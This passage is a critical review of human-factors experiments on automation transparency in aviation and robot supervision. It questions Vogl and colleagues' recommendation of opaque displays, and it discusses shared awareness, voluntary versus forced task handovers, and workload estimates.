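Vogl and colleagues tested 24 Army aviators who had flown about 2,600 hours on average. Each completed four ten-minute sessions in a simple simulator, where they responded to warning lights, answered radio calls, kept a moving circle on a target and balanced fuel between tanks. When the estimated workload became too high, the automation offered to take over a task or simply took it. When the estimated workload became too low, the automation offered to hand a task back or simply did so.

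In the transparent sessions, a panel displayed the estimated workload and the thresholds that triggered the automation. Without the panel, pilots saw only the switches for each task. The panel also let pilots change some of the settings behind the automation's decisions, so the comparison did not isolate the effect of disclosure.

Vogl and colleagues conclude that transparency increased workload and reduced situation awareness, and they recommend opaque displays as the default for Army aviation. Their averages do not support such a simple conclusion. The table below combines the voluntary and forced sessions. Higher scores are better, except for rated workload.

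| Measure | Without the panel | With the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency at handling several tasks | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Score for responding to warning lights | 65.2 | 67.5 |
| Awareness questions about what would happen next | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| Awareness questions about what things meant | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Pilots' rating of workload, from 0 to 100 | 61.4 | 61.0 |

Pilots with the panel handled several tasks more efficiently, did better with the warning lights and were much better at anticipating events. They rated their workload about the same, and only their comprehension was clearly worse.

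The contradiction seems to come from reversed scales. Vogl and colleagues multiplied the efficiency scores by −1 so that a higher number would mean more workload, but they then appear to have read a high number as greater efficiency. Something similar happened with awareness. They combined several measures into one score that separated the two displays, with a negative weight on the questions about future events. Opaque displays scored higher partly because pilots anticipated less, yet the report describes the result as better anticipation.

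The study suggests that the panel reduced comprehension, most of all when the automation took tasks without asking. In those sessions, the average comprehension score was 0.70 without the panel and 0.57 with it. When pilots decided for themselves, the scores were 0.85 and 0.82. Even so, the study does not justify a preference for opaque displays, unless the labels in the published table are wrong.

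### Evidence on shared awareness and intent

A few of the experiments bear on parts of the shared-awareness definition.

Guznov and colleagues (2020) studied transparency and team orientation in people who supervised a robot following a path. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe what appears to be the same experiment. Participants put the robot back on its track whenever it strayed. In one version, the robot reported the obstacle it had detected and which way it was turning. In a fuller version, it also reported that it was turning to avoid a collision.

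The fuller messages improved neither awareness nor performance. Workload rose, mainly on the physical demand scale, which the researchers attributed to the extra reading. This is a weak test of shared intent because anyone who knows that a robot is turning away from an obstacle can guess why, and because the messages went in only one direction. The reviews discuss the effects of these messages but not the effects of team orientation, which might have been more informative about working toward a common goal.

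Two studies of uninhabited aircraft come closer to an exchange. Operators supervised several aircraft, steered them away from hazards and searched for items of interest. The aircraft communicated what they could do by displaying their flight paths and through dialogue in ordinary language. One aircraft sent a message requesting that the operator control its altitude and speed and stating that it could still follow its flight path. Operators' awareness improved and their workload fell.

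That message proposes who should do what, which a list of the aircraft's current settings would not do. Lyons would place this information in the teamwork model. But the results do not show that dialogue was necessary. A line on the screen stating that altitude and speed were now the operator's job might have worked as well. The awareness scores also covered only the operator.

Vogl and colleagues also compared voluntary handovers, in which the automation suggested a change and the pilot decided, with forced ones, in which the automation acted alone. Comprehension scores averaged 0.84 in the voluntary sessions and 0.64 in the forced sessions (p < 0.001), a larger difference than the panel made.

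Part of the advantage may come from memory, because one comprehension question asked which tasks had been automated in the previous round, and people remember their own decisions better than changes made for them. That would still help the drone crew, since an operator who has to approve drone 2's recall is more likely to know afterwards that it happened. But the operator might still not know why it happened, and the planner might still have the wrong priorities.

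Pilots also spent less of their viewing time on the automated fuel task when they had chosen to hand it over, about 13% compared with 26% after forced handovers. Vogl and colleagues interpret this as greater trust, which is plausible. But pilots who control the timing may also hand over a task when it needs little attention, and would then look at it less whether or not they trusted the automation.

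None of the experiments in van de Merwe and colleagues' review, including these, is described as measuring how accurate the machine's information about the operator was. The awareness measures the review lists all concern the human. The studies of crews with a synthetic pilot examined coordination in both directions, but they compared kinds of teammate, not degrees of transparency.

The aviator study has the data for such a check. Its automation acted on a workload estimate calculated from the tasks in progress, and the pilots rated their own workload every 30 seconds. The average estimate was higher in voluntary sessions than in forced ones (25.3 against 22.7), but the pilots' ratings were lower (5.1 against 5.5 on a ten-point scale). Neither difference was statistically significant, and forced handovers lower the estimate by design, because the automation removes tasks whenever the estimate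 gets too high. Still, if the pattern is real, pilots felt slightly busier in the forced sessions even though the automation's estimate of their workload was lower. Vogl and colleagues analysed the estimate and the ratings together as measures of workload and did not test one against the other.
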